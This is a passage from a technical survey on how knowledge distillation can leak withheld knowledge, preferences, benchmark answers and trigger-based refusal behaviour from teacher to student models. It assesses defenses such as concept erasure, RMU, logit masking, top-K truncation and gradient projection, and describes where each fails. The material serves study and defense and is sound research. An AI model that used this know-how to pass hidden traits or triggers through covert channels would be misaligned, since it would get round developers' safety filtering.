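In the earlier LEACE example, the marked text at (5, 5) moved to (0.8, −0.6). Suppose a second marked text, which describes a different step of the same procedure, has the hidden state (3.4, 6.2). LEACE moves it to (−0.8, 0.6). The two states differ by (1.6, −1.2) both before and after erasure, so LEACE removed what they had in common and kept the whole difference between the steps.

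Erasing a yes-or-no label removes one dimension of the hidden state, leaving 4,095 in a teacher such as Qwen3-8B. Erasing a label with $k$ categories removes at most $k-1$ dimensions, so the developer could remove more by adding a category for every fact. But the developer would need many examples of each fact, in effect a labeled textbook on the hazard, and removing each direction might also remove harmless knowledge. Erasure is therefore better suited to a single trait than to a body of knowledge. If a preference passes to the student as one steering vector, as one account of subliminal learning proposes, removing one direction could be enough to block it.

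A nonlinear eraser has the same limitation. Making the hidden state independent of the label "concerns subject X" does not make it independent of the individual facts about X, because the label doesn't distinguish between them.

### What the student can still compute

The student also receives the text, so it could infer the subject even if the developer removed every sign of it from the teacher's hidden states. A sentence about growing bacteria would still contain the word "bacteria". If the student is trained to match the teacher only at layer 10, the matching loss doesn't stop it from recomputing the erased direction at layer 11. A loss on the logits would encourage this, because information about the subject helps predict the next word.

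Belrose and colleagues' single-layer experiments on BERT are consistent with this. Erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time changed the model's predictions only slightly for layers before the eighth, and most at the eleventh of its twelve layers. Later layers may have rebuilt the information from the surrounding words, or the early layers' copy may never have been important.

Pont and Garth took 20 visual concepts from the hidden states of an image classifier and tested how well linear probes could recover them from smaller networks trained on the same images. The probes explained about 42% of the variation in one small network and 53% in another, though neither had learned from the larger classifier. A network trained on the same data as a teacher can therefore learn much of what the teacher represents without distillation.

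The student can recompute a text's subject from the text itself, but it can't recover a fact stored only in the teacher. If no permitted text names Quellmoor as the town of the kite festival and no other signal reveals it, a student that rebuilds the "kite festival" direction still lacks that fact. Erasing the subject is therefore mostly wasted effort. Removing facts that the text doesn't contain could work, but a subject label tends to miss them.

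### Which side the projection is on

The developer can apply the learned projection to the student's hidden states or to the teacher's erased ones:

$$\lVert Wh_S-r(h_T)\rVert^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad\lVert h_S-V\,r(h_T)\rVert^2$$

When the matrix $W$ is applied to the student's hidden state, the student can keep the concept as long as $W$ removes it, since a perfect match requires only that $W\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_S,z)=0$. Suppose the student's hidden state has two numbers, the first for harmless content and the second for the concept, and $W=(1,0)$. The loss depends only on the first number, so its gradient with respect to the second is zero and the student can store the concept there.

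When the matrix is on the teacher's side, a perfect match makes the student's hidden state a linear function of guarded vectors, so $\mathrm{Cov}(h_S,z)=V\,\mathrm{Cov}(r(h_T),z)=0$. The student has no spare coordinate in which to keep the concept, and the loss pushes the student to remove any linear trace of it at that layer. Directly comparing hidden states of equal width, as in the *OPRD* experiments, has the same effect.

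In the second arrangement, the loss is also zero if both $V$ and the student's hidden states are zero. The developer has to prevent this, for instance by fixing $V$ in advance or adding a loss on the logits.

The difference may be smaller in practice, because students are usually narrower than their teachers. A student with 1,000 dimensions that has to match a teacher's 4,000 will tend to use all 1,000, because ignoring one would make the match worse. If $W$ preserves all of the student's dimensions, a perfect match protects the student's states in the first arrangement too. However, real matches are imperfect, and the student may still encode a concept that helps it predict text, even if this slightly increases the feature loss.

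Neither arrangement prevents the student from storing the concept in an exclusive-or pattern. Belrose and colleagues suggest building concept scrubbing into training but leave open whether gradient descent would bypass it by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

### Replacing the whole hidden state

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is an existing unlearning method that is closely related to feature distillation. It trains a copy of a model to match the original's hidden states on retained text and a random direction on hazardous text. In its basic form the loss at the chosen layer is

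$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\lVert h-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retained}}\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the copy's hidden state, $h_0$ the original model's, $u$ a fixed random direction, $c$ its length and $\alpha$ the weight on preserving everything else. The original model acts as the teacher and the copy as the student, and hazardous passages get a replacement target instead of an erased one.

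RMU avoids the main weakness of a subject label by giving every hazardous position the same target, so even a nonlinear student can't use the target to learn the order of the steps or any other difference within the subject. But the target makes the subject obvious, because the copy has to recognize hazardous text to produce the random direction, whereas LEACE is meant to make marked and unmarked text look alike. RMU's choice seems better for keeping a procedure secret, since the student can usually tell the subject from the text anyway. RMU still depends on a classifier to find the hazardous passages, because the second term copies whatever the classifier misses.

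RMU trains a copy that starts with the original model's weights, so the copy already has the knowledge, and training may divert that knowledge without removing it. A new student in distillation would start without the knowledge. A developer could train that student directly on RMU's targets, or first apply RMU to the teacher and then distill from the teacher's outputs.

### Erased features and new students

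None of the erasure experiments described above trained a new student network on the erased features. They tested LEACE, Obliviator and the newer methods with probes and simple task classifiers, which learn from the erased vectors but don't read the original input. The results therefore show what information remains in those vectors, but not what a student that also reads the text would learn from them.

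Pont and Garth come closest, because their framework covers both erasure and transfer to a student. It summarizes how strongly a network represents each concept and how much the concepts interfere with one another. A developer could take a teacher's summary, set one concept to zero and train a student to match the result. Pont and Garth tested erasure on the fixed outputs of pretrained models and transfer on separate image classifiers, so the combination remains untried.

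Their transfer experiments do show which signals carried concepts to a student. In the smaller network, probes recovered about 42% of the variation without a teacher and 54% with ordinary logit distillation. FitNet, an early form of feature distillation, gave 41%. SPKD, which matches how similar the teacher's activations are for different images, reached 55%, and a loss designed to transfer these concepts reached 60%. In the second network, logit distillation again beat FitNet, 67% to 54%.

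These are harmless visual concepts, and the probes measured only what was linearly readable. Still, distilling from logits alone transferred about as much of the teacher's concepts as the better of the two standard feature losses. A developer who erases a concept from the hidden states but leaves the logits untouched could therefore miss a major route to the student.

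## Small-network experiments on withheld classes and examples

Small networks can show what a new student learns from an incomplete signal, because the experimenter knows exactly what is missing and can repeat the training many times. Over the years, researchers have withheld more of the signal, first the images of one digit and then every output that stands for a digit. Finally, they used facts with no pattern from which a student could guess the missing answers.

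### A digit the student never saw

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large teacher that made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

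They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student made 206 errors on the full test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3, so it still recognized 87% of the 3s.

The student could do this because the teacher gives every image a score for every digit. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, one image of a 2 has a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, while another 2 may have the reverse. At temperature 20, the first image's soft label would make 3 about half as likely as 2, and 7 about a third as likely. Tens of thousands of such labels show the student which features make an image look more like a 3.

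Most of the errors occurred because the student, which was trained without any 3s, learned a bias for that digit that was much too low. This bias is a constant that the output layer adds to the digit's logit for every image. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, total errors fell to 109, including 14 on 3s, and the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s. They chose the value that worked best on the test set, which gave the student a little outside help, though a single constant can't describe the shape of a 3.

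In a harsher version, the student trained only on images of 7s and 8s. Its error rate on all ten digits was 47.3%, but fell to 13.2% when the researchers lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6. The 7s and 8s make up about a fifth of the test set, so even if every error was on another digit, the student recognized about five in six images of the eight digits missing from its training.

Removing the 3s is like deleting hazardous documents from the distillation text while leaving the teacher's scores on all other text unchanged. In this experiment, removing the 3s was not enough.

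*Subclass Distillation* (2020) describes an experiment that also withheld part of each label. Its teacher learned to classify digits as 0–4 or 5–9, and sorted the images in each range into five subclasses of its own. The student saw only the relative probabilities of the subclasses within each range, not the probability of either range. It still learned to tell the ranges apart with an error rate of 2.06%, compared with 1.23% for a student trained by ordinary distillation. The teacher was probably confident about the subclass in the correct range and less sure in the other. A student that copies this pattern has to score one subclass in the correct range well above the other four, and that score will often be the highest of all ten.

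### Outputs that stand for no digit

Cloud and colleagues withheld all ten digit scores from the student. They gave the teacher a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained it on MNIST using only the digit outputs. Training also changed the extra outputs, because they are computed from the same hidden layers. A student with the teacher's starting weights then learned to match the extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training data included no digit images, labels or digit scores. With three extra outputs, it classified over 50% of the test images correctly (guessing would give about 10%), according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

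*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* repeats the experiment on a network with one hidden layer and adds controls.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Same start, training only the hidden layers | 73.11% |
| Same start, training only the extra outputs' weights | 8.37% |

The student with different starting weights did no better than guessing, so the extra outputs do not encode the digits in a form that every network can use. This fits the theorem that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher tends to move in the teacher's direction. The last two rows show that the transfer happens through the hidden layers. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of extra outputs and leveled off at between five and ten outputs. Random noise also worked better than real MNIST images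 as input for distillation, so distilling on inputs unrelated to the withheld subject is not necessarily safer.

Kitkana and Arora ran the experiment with three extra outputs and 100 random seeds. Average accuracy was 55.3%, but individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%, so estimating leakage from only one or two runs could be misleading.

They also tested whether the weak alignment they had measured between the student's updates and digit learning caused the transfer. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for matching the extra outputs and $g_t$ the gradient for classifying digits. Whenever the two had a positive inner product, they replaced $g_d$ with

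$$\tilde g_d=g_d-\frac{g_d\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert^2}\,g_t$$

This removes the part of the update that improves digit classification. For example, if $g_t=(0,1)$ and $g_d=(5,0.1)$, the student uses $(5,0)$ instead, which is almost the same step. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The small component along $g_t$ therefore accounted for nearly all the transfer.

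This would be an attractive defense if the developer could calculate $g_t$. Calculating it requires labeled examples of the withheld task throughout training, and the correction might not protect against parts of a hazard that those examples don't cover.

Liminal training needs no such examples. It penalizes the student for moving away from the starting model's outputs. Yanagisawa and colleagues reported in 2025 that it suppresses subliminal learning in small language models. Kitkana and Arora applied the penalty at full strength for the first of five passes through the data, then gradually reduced it to zero. The student learned digits more slowly at first but caught up as the penalty faded. Its final accuracy averaged 49.0%, compared with 55.3% without the penalty. The method reduced the alignment early in training but did not remove it, and a test that stopped after the first pass would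 have made the defense look much better than it was.

### Which parts have to match

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Noise* that starting the student from scratch does not always prevent this kind of leak, despite the earlier failure with different starting weights. They gave the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time. New hidden layers weakened the transfer, but it returned when there were enough extra outputs. Transfer occurred even when the student was a convolutional network, which has a different design from the teacher, and shared only the teacher's starting output weights.

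New weights for the extra outputs strongly suppressed the transfer, and new weights for the digit outputs reduced accuracy to chance. The student never trains its digit outputs in this experiment, so they work only if its hidden layers are arranged as the teacher's were. If only the digit outputs have new weights, the student may be unable to classify digits but still learn useful hidden features, which could give it a head start in a relearning test. The theory of Brockers and colleagues predicts that nothing recoverable is transferred when the hidden layers and the extra outputs both have new weights.

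Accuracy depended on both the number of extra outputs and the number of noise images. With 1,000 noise images per pass, accuracy leveled off at about 29% no matter how many extra outputs there were. With a single extra output and many more images, it reached about 83% before declining. Storing fewer scores per position may therefore do little to limit a leak if the student trains on very many positions.

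Transfer also failed in some networks with matching outputs. Students much narrower than the teacher couldn't reproduce its signal, and much wider ones overfitted the noise. When the last hidden layer was very wide, transfer collapsed even with identical starting weights, mainly because the weights of the student's extra outputs drifted during training.

### Facts without a pattern

A student can learn the shapes of digits from related examples. Some hazardous knowledge, such as a particular temperature or quantity, is more arbitrary. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested whether soft labels also leak facts that nobody could work out from other facts.

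In the simplest experiment, the inputs were points on a plane, each randomly assigned one of three class labels. The teacher memorized all the labels, and students then trained on 60% of the points. Students trained only on the class labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, which is close to guessing, while those trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50%. With 20 classes and a larger network, the figures were about 6% and 66%.

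This is possible because the teacher uses the same weights for every point. To memorize a held-out point, it has to bend the boundaries between its classes, which can also change its probabilities at nearby points. A student that matches those probabilities reproduces some of the change in the boundaries.

Behrens and Zdeborová then used addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 plus 50 gives 37. They trained the teacher, a one-layer transformer, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Such networks first memorize the answers and learn the rule only after much longer training, so the researchers could stop one teacher early, when it had memorized its pairs but learned little of the rule.

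Students distilled on part of the teacher's training pairs were tested on two sets of pairs they hadn't seen, one that the teacher had memorized and one that it had never seen either. At a temperature of 10, students did better on the memorized set. As they trained on more of the teacher's pairs, their score reached 100% on that set but only approached the teacher's own low score on the other. The students were therefore learning what this teacher had memorized rather than how to add.

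### The effect of temperature

At a temperature of 0.1, the result no longer depended on the teacher. Students with enough examples learned the rule on their own and outperformed the teacher that had only memorized its pairs.

In the earlier baking example, soda's probability at a temperature of 0.1 is about two in a billion, so the soft label is practically the same as the correct-token label. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities of yeast, soda, salt and gravel are 0.33, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.17, and the student has to match the whole pattern closely to get a low loss. As the temperature increases without limit, all four probabilities approach 0.25 and the pattern disappears.

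A developer could therefore reduce this kind of leak by lowering the temperature, but would also lose much of the benefit of soft labels. In the same experiments, when the teacher had learned the rule, a high temperature let its students generalize almost immediately and from less data. Lowering the temperature also doesn't delete the information, because anyone with sufficiently precise probabilities can still calculate the gaps between logits.

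### When the student can solve for the teacher

For a linear model, we can calculate how many examples a student needs to recover everything the teacher memorized. Suppose the teacher has $d$ weights and computes one logit, $z=w\cdot x$, whose sign determines which of two classes it predicts. Each visible example, together with its logit, gives one equation in the $d$ unknown weights.

For instance, a teacher with weights (2, −1) memorizes three inputs. The student receives the logits for two of them, 2 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), which determine both weights. The student can then calculate the held-out logit for (1, 3) as $2\times1-1\times3=-1$, which gives the correct class.

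If the teacher memorizes $n$ random examples and the student sees a share $\rho$ of them, the student can identify the teacher once $\rho n\ge d$. The teacher can memorize at most about $2d$ examples with random labels, by a result known as Cover's theorem. Full recovery of everything the teacher memorized is therefore possible when

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\le\frac{n}{d}\le 2$$

This requires the student to see at least half of the examples. With 1,600 weights and 80% of the examples visible, the threshold is at $n=2{,}000$, or 1.25 examples per weight. In the experiment, students passed 99% accuracy on the held-out 20% at about 1.26 examples per weight. Some information leaked below the threshold, where held-out accuracy could exceed 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

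The threshold also depends on the number of classes. A linear teacher with $c$ classes has $c$ times as many weights, but each soft label provides $c-1$ gaps between logits. So the student still needs only about $d$ examples, while the teacher can memorize many more. Behrens and Zdeborová found that, measured in examples per weight, the identifiability threshold fell in proportion to $1/c$, while the teacher's capacity fell only in proportion to $1/\log c$. If this pattern continues, a student could recover everything from a much smaller share of the examples when the teacher has many classes.

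Networks with a hidden layer behaved less predictably. In some runs with 100 classes, the student's accuracy on held-out examples stayed at an intermediate level for a while, then jumped to 100% together with its training accuracy. Before the jump, its training accuracy was close to that of a student trained on soft labels shuffled among examples of the same class. This suggests that the student first memorizes individual soft labels and only later learns the function that produced them, so a leak test on an early checkpoint could miss most of what the student learns by the end of training.

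### Removing examples or removing scores

Behrens and Zdeborová also compared two ways to hide one class out of 100. In the first, they removed every training example of the class but left its probability in the soft labels of all other examples. Students still did well on held-out examples of the class, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with a missing digit. In the second, they kept the examples but set the class's probability to zero in all other soft labels. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the other classes remained almost normal.

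This is encouraging for a developer who wants to mask tokens, because removing the scores lowered accuracy on the class much more than removing the examples did. However, a target of zero also trains the student to avoid the class, so the low accuracy doesn't prove that the student had learned nothing about it. Raising the class's bias, as Hinton and colleagues did, would help to show whether the student had learned about the class but was trained not to predict it.

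Removing small probabilities also reduced the leak. Zeroing only the smallest of the 100 entries in each soft label lowered held-out accuracy considerably in settings where the student otherwise recovered the teacher exactly. Behrens and Zdeborová therefore suspect that top-K distillation may prevent a student from recovering memorized facts. The false targets of zero may again account for part of the effect.

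Distilling from internal representations can also reveal withheld data. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* reports that students learned about held-out memorized data when they trained on similarities between the teacher's embeddings (its internal vectors for different inputs).

### Random facts in GPT-2

The test closest to a language model used GPT-2. The 6,000 inputs were sequences of three random numbers, such as "429_3507_345", each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. The researchers replaced the usual next-token output with a classifier, trained a teacher on all the sequences, and distilled students at a temperature of 20.

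| Share of sequences the student saw | Accuracy on held-out sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

The student that saw only 1,200 sequences correctly classified about 1,000 of the other 4,800, while guessing would get about 0.1% right. No student recovered all the held-out facts in any of the several settings tested.

The teacher and student both started from a pretrained GPT-2, so their similar starting weights may have contributed to the leak. Training a student from its own random weights would show how much the soft labels transfer without that similarity.

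### From small networks to language models

These designs are strong because they leave the student few ways to learn the answer except from the teacher. Noise images contain no digits, and a random label can't be inferred from the input, so a student that does better than chance almost certainly learned from the teacher. Experiments on language models trained on ordinary text rarely support such a clear conclusion, because the student may have learned part of the answer from the permitted text.

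The small number of classes makes the leak easier to produce in one respect. In the missing-digit experiment, more than 50,000 images came with a score for the digit 3. A language model with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens may give a hazard-linked token a noticeable probability in very few contexts, and top-K storage would discard it in most others. To reproduce a hazardous procedure, a student would also have to produce the right words in the right order over many positions, whereas a student in these experiments only has to choose the correct class.

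It is not clear whether leaks grow or shrink as the number of classes rises. Brockers and colleagues found that transfer through 50 extra outputs weakened when the teacher had to distinguish more kinds of handwritten characters. Behrens and Zdeborová's thresholds suggest that leaks grow with more classes, because each soft label in their experiments also became longer. Logit distillation over a full vocabulary more closely resembles Behrens and Zdeborová's setup, while storing a fixed number of logits somewhat resembles that of Brockers and colleagues.

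Most of these students also had the same design as their teachers, and some had the same starting weights, whereas students in commercial distillation are usually smaller. Hinton and colleagues' student was smaller than its teacher, and Behrens and Zdeborová still found leaks when they varied the student's hidden layer from 100 to 2,000 neurons while the teacher's had 500. A difference in size is therefore not a reliable safeguard, but these experiments didn't test a language model distilled into one with a tenth of its parameters.

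Behrens and Zdeborová's students received unusually dense supervision, training repeatedly on 20 to 80% of a list of facts with complete soft labels. A developer who flags an entire hazardous subject would leave the student with few or none of the neighboring facts. But language models train on far more data. Gemma 3's 14 trillion tokens with 256 logits each amount to about 3.6 quadrillion values, or thousands for every weight of a trillion-parameter teacher. A shortage of equations would therefore not prevent a student from identifying such a teacher, although most of those values probably depend very little on the weights that store the hazard.

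The mechanism may also differ between the digit experiment and language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that the digit experiment works with plain gradient descent when all the weights are trained, but that training only the biases leaves accuracy near chance. In its language-model experiments, the transfer required Adam and low-rank fine-tuning, and a single vector added to the hidden states could account for it. The percentages from the digit experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much a language model would leak.

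## Language-model experiments with tokens removed or unrelated text

Tang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to masking logits in a real distillation run. They removed animal names from the loss while a student learned from a teacher that preferred bears. They made the teacher by fine-tuning Pythia-160M, an open language model, on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how popular bears are. On 50 prompts such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the", the teacher gave "bear" an average probability of 27.6%, up from 0.1% before fine-tuning.

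The student was a fresh copy of Pythia-160M. It wrote continuations for 20,000 openings of ordinary documents and trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every token it had written. Control students did the same with a placebo teacher, which had trained on similar documents without animals. Transfer was the difference between the two groups in the probability of "bear".

### Removing the animals' names

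A word filter kept nearly all references to bears out of the student's text, but it didn't change the teacher's probabilities. On that text, the teacher ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original Pythia-160M did. They were still rare, and none was among the 20 tokens that appeared most often in the teacher's top ten.

When the loss included only the top ten tokens, removing the 43 animal-name tokens from both models' softmax drastically reduced the transfer, but the students still preferred bears more than the controls did. The size of this remaining effect is uncertain because the comparison used only three students, all with the same teacher. Tang and colleagues report similar results for other animals and for preferences among trees and colors.

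A repeat of the test used three teachers and nine Pythia-410M students. Pythia-410M has more layers and a wider hidden state than the teacher model, so the two can't share starting weights. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the transfer.

These results suggest that the preference reaches the student in two ways. Any student can learn it from the probabilities of the names, and masking stops that. A student that starts from the teacher's base model can also learn some of it from other tokens. The masked names received no gradient and the output head was frozen, so the student's preference could rise only through changes in its hidden states.

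However, the list of names was incomplete. The tokenizer splits "bears" without a leading space into two tokens, and the researchers left such spellings in the loss. The list also omitted words associated with bears, such as "cub". Tang and colleagues caution that tokens closely related to the animals may have carried the remaining preference. These tokens are probably not the whole explanation, because they were also available to Pythia-410M, which learned almost nothing from them. With the names in the loss and K = 10, Pythia-410M acquired more of the preference than Pythia-160M did from the same kind of teacher, so it wasn't simply a less responsive student.

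### Keeping fewer tokens

Storing fewer of the teacher's probabilities did not prevent the leak. Transfer was positive at every reported value of K, the number of tokens kept in the loss, and peaked when K was 5 to 30 instead of the full 50,304. The researchers excluded the students trained at K = 1 because their writing had deteriorated so much.

The loss may explain part of the peak, because truncating to the top K tokens scales up the probabilities that the student learns to match. If the top ten tokens hold 60% of the probability and "bear" has 3%, the student learns to give it 5%. A smaller K scales up the name's probability more but includes the name at fewer positions. For the larger student, even K = 1,000 included the bear token at only 28% of positions.

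In Behrens and Zdeborová's small networks, removing the smallest probabilities reduced the leak. The bear preference differs because fine-tuning pushed the name into the teacher's top ten. Truncation is likely to help only if the withheld information is in the tail of the distribution, but a hazardous answer that the teacher has learned well will often be at the top.

Using fewer distinct texts didn't reduce the transfer much either. A few hundred, each reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

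### Teachers from other model families

Tang and colleagues also distilled with the full vocabulary and the animal names left in. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The pairs included Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, an OLMo model, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher transferred more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model did.

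The theorem about shared starting weights gives no reason to expect transfer in mixed pairs, but in these runs the student could learn the preference directly from the names' probabilities, which doesn't require shared weights. Masking the names removed most of the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. This suggests that it would have done the same in other mixed pairs, but the researchers didn't test masking on those.

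The strength of the teacher's preference poorly predicted how much of it the students would acquire. Mentioning bears near the beginning of the synthetic documents instead of near the end left the teacher about as biased, but its students acquired far less of the preference. Documents written in the first person produced the most biased teacher and the least transfer. A developer therefore can't judge how much of a preference a teacher's logits will pass on just by asking the teacher questions.

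Transfer also depends on the student's stage of training. Teachers from late in Pythia's pretraining passed almost none of the preference to a student that had completed only 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps. Students began to acquire it between steps 2,000 and 4,000, within the first 3% of pretraining. A leak test that uses a very early checkpoint as the student could therefore miss the transfer.

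### A preference as one direction

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers an explanation for why a preference can survive the removal of its name. In this account, fine-tuning the teacher has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector $s$, called a steering vector, to its hidden states. The student then learns to add a similar vector. If $w_v$ is token $v$'s row in the output head, adding $s$ to the last hidden state changes the token's logit by

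$$\Delta z_v=w_v\cdot s$$

The vector therefore changes the logits of many tokens at every position, and a mask hides only a few of those changes.

In an invented example with two-dimensional hidden states, the rows are (1, 0) for "honey", (0, 1) for "tree", (1, 1) for "forest" and (2, 0) for "bear". The steering vector (0.5, 0) raises the teacher's logit for "bear" by 1 and its logit for "honey" by 0.5 relative to "tree". The developer masks "bear" and "forest", leaving "honey" and "tree" visible. The smallest change to the student's hidden state that matches the teacher's change on these two tokens is (0.25, −0.25), which raises the student's logit for "bear" by 0.5. If "forest" is also visible, the only exact match is (0.5, 0), which raises the student's logit for "bear" by 1.

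Because $s$ is the same everywhere, the student can combine evidence from many positions, so a preference could survive even a very small K. This account would also explain why it helps for the teacher and student to share a base model. A student whose row for "bear" was (0, 2) would lower that logit by 0.5 after the same small change. In real models, related words have related rows, so the difference between two language models should usually be less extreme.

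Tang and colleagues' results support only part of this account. They extracted a steering vector from each teacher and tested whether adding it to the student produced the teacher's preference. When it did, distillation on the teacher's number sequences also tended to transfer the preference. But they could no longer detect this association after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference.

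Tang and colleagues also found transfer under conditions where none had appeared in the steering-vector experiments. Pythia-160M students acquired a preference with plain gradient descent, even when the researchers trained all the weights, provided the learning rate was much higher than for Adam. The researchers note that Nief and colleagues, as well as Morgulis and Hewitt, had also observed transfer with plain gradient descent at a suitable learning rate. Switching optimizers or training all the weights is therefore not a reliable defense. If either seems to prevent transfer, the learning rate may just have been too low.

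If a trait depends mainly on one vector, subtracting that vector from the teacher's hidden states before computing the logits would correct the logits of all tokens at once, including tokens missing from the mask.

### Preferences in lists of numbers

In separate experiments by Tang and colleagues, the student never saw the teacher's probabilities. The teacher wrote lists of numbers, a filter discarded any other output, and the student trained on 10,000 of these lists as ordinary text. The table shows the share of student runs that ended with a higher probability for the teacher's animal than any control run, and the median gain among those runs.

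| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

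Whether the teacher and student share a model makes a large difference in these experiments, unlike in distillation from the full set of probabilities. Median gains between different models are small, but one run with different starting weights and data order gained 61.1 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in a normal training run.

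The order of the numbers often did not matter. The researchers replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones, drawn in proportion to how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. These artificial lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. The student can therefore acquire the preference from how often the teacher chooses each permitted token.

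### Benchmark answers through unrelated text

Mansurov and colleagues also distilled students on lists of numbers, but their teachers had memorized answers to the science test GPQA, a body of knowledge much more complex than a preference for bears. They also trained teachers on ARC-Challenge, a test of school-level science. Students trained on logits received the teacher's top 1,000 logits at each position. None of the distillation text contained benchmark questions or answers.

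The results for Qwen3-0.6B are the most informative because Mansurov and colleagues also distilled it from a clean teacher that had not been trained on the benchmarks. Before distillation, the student scored 26.3% on GPQA and 50.0% on ARC-Challenge. The table gives its accuracy after distillation, in percent.

| Distillation signal | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, benchmark teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, benchmark teacher |
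|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text only | 28.3 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| Numbers, logits | 28.3 | 29.3 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| Instructions, text only | 26.3 | 31.3 | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Instructions, logits | 25.8 | 29.8 | 49.0 | 56.7 |

Distillation on numbers raised the four students' GPQA scores by an average of 3.2 points with text and 1.9 points with logits. But for Qwen3-0.6B, the clean teacher alone accounts for 2.0 points in both cases. The benchmark teacher's memorization added only three correct answers with text and two with logits.

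The GPQA test has 198 questions, so the standard error of a score near 30% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{198}}\approx0.033$$

or 3.3 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Even the largest gap in the GPQA columns, 5.1 points for written replies to instructions, is therefore only 1.1 standard errors.

A question-by-question comparison could be more precise, because both students answer the same test. The largest gap is ten questions, which would be statistically significant only if exactly one student was right on about 26 questions or fewer. If both students guessed independently, exactly one would be right on about 80.

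GPQA scores rose above their starting point in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and signal. This consistency makes a small leak plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish one, because the students shared two teachers and a single set of questions, and each combination was trained only once. The evidence is weakest for number lists.

The ARC-Challenge results are much stronger statistically. The test has 1,172 questions, so the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. Students of the benchmark teacher outscored students of the clean one by 3.5 points when trained on number logits and by 7.7 to 8.9 points when trained on the other signals. However, the benchmark teachers had trained on the separate training questions, not the test answers. The student could have learned a general skill at such tests, perhaps including how to answer with a single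 letter. Transmitting such a skill through a list of numbers still matters, but these results don't show that the student learned specific facts.

The Gemma students gained little on ARC-Challenge. The larger one already scored 89.4% before distillation, so it had little room to improve.

The teachers with a refusal trigger also passed some of their behavior to students through number lists, mainly through the logits rather than the text. Averaged over four triggers and four students, the rate of triggered refusals was 2.2% before distillation, 9.9% after distillation on number logits, and 2.1% after distillation on number text. No student repeated the teacher's fixed refusal sentence word for word, so a test that searched for that sentence would have missed even the large leak through instruction logits.

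### When test answers leak

An earlier experiment found a much larger leak. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained a two-layer version of BERT on the GPQA test until it scored 95.5%. They then distilled a student of the same design on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, using both the correct answers and the teacher's logits. The student scored 73.9% on GPQA, which it had never seen. The same network scored 25.8% when it trained on medical questions without the teacher.

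A BERT student reached 48.5% even when the teacher's logits made up only a tenth of the loss. Replacing the medical questions with RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset, still gave 69.2%. The leak was smaller in larger and more recent models. A three-billion-parameter Llama student reached 39.4%, although its teacher had memorized the whole test.

The type of distillation text probably matters. MedMCQA and RACE are multiple-choice tests like GPQA, so the student copied the teacher's scores for the same kind of answer it later had to give. This resembles the missing-digit experiment, where every image came with a score for the digit 3. Number lists and open-ended instructions don't match the test this directly.

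*Training on the Test Model* (2024) reports a similar effect in models that rank search results. Students improved significantly when their teachers' training examples included test data, even if it made up less than 0.1% of them. Students improved even when they learned only the order in which the teacher ranked documents. A developer who hides the exact scores but keeps their order may therefore still leak the withheld information.

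Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) reported more reassuring results in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*. Across eight classification benchmarks, a contaminated teacher raised its student's test score much less than training directly on the test would have. The increase was statistically significant on only two benchmarks. They suggest that developers could use distillation to clean up after a model has trained on test data.

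Luo and colleagues found that leakage arose mainly where the training examples differed considerably from the test examples. When they increased this difference in two benchmarks with negligible leakage, the leakage became more significant. This may be because a student can learn the task from the training examples alone when the two sets are similar, so the teacher's extra knowledge adds little.

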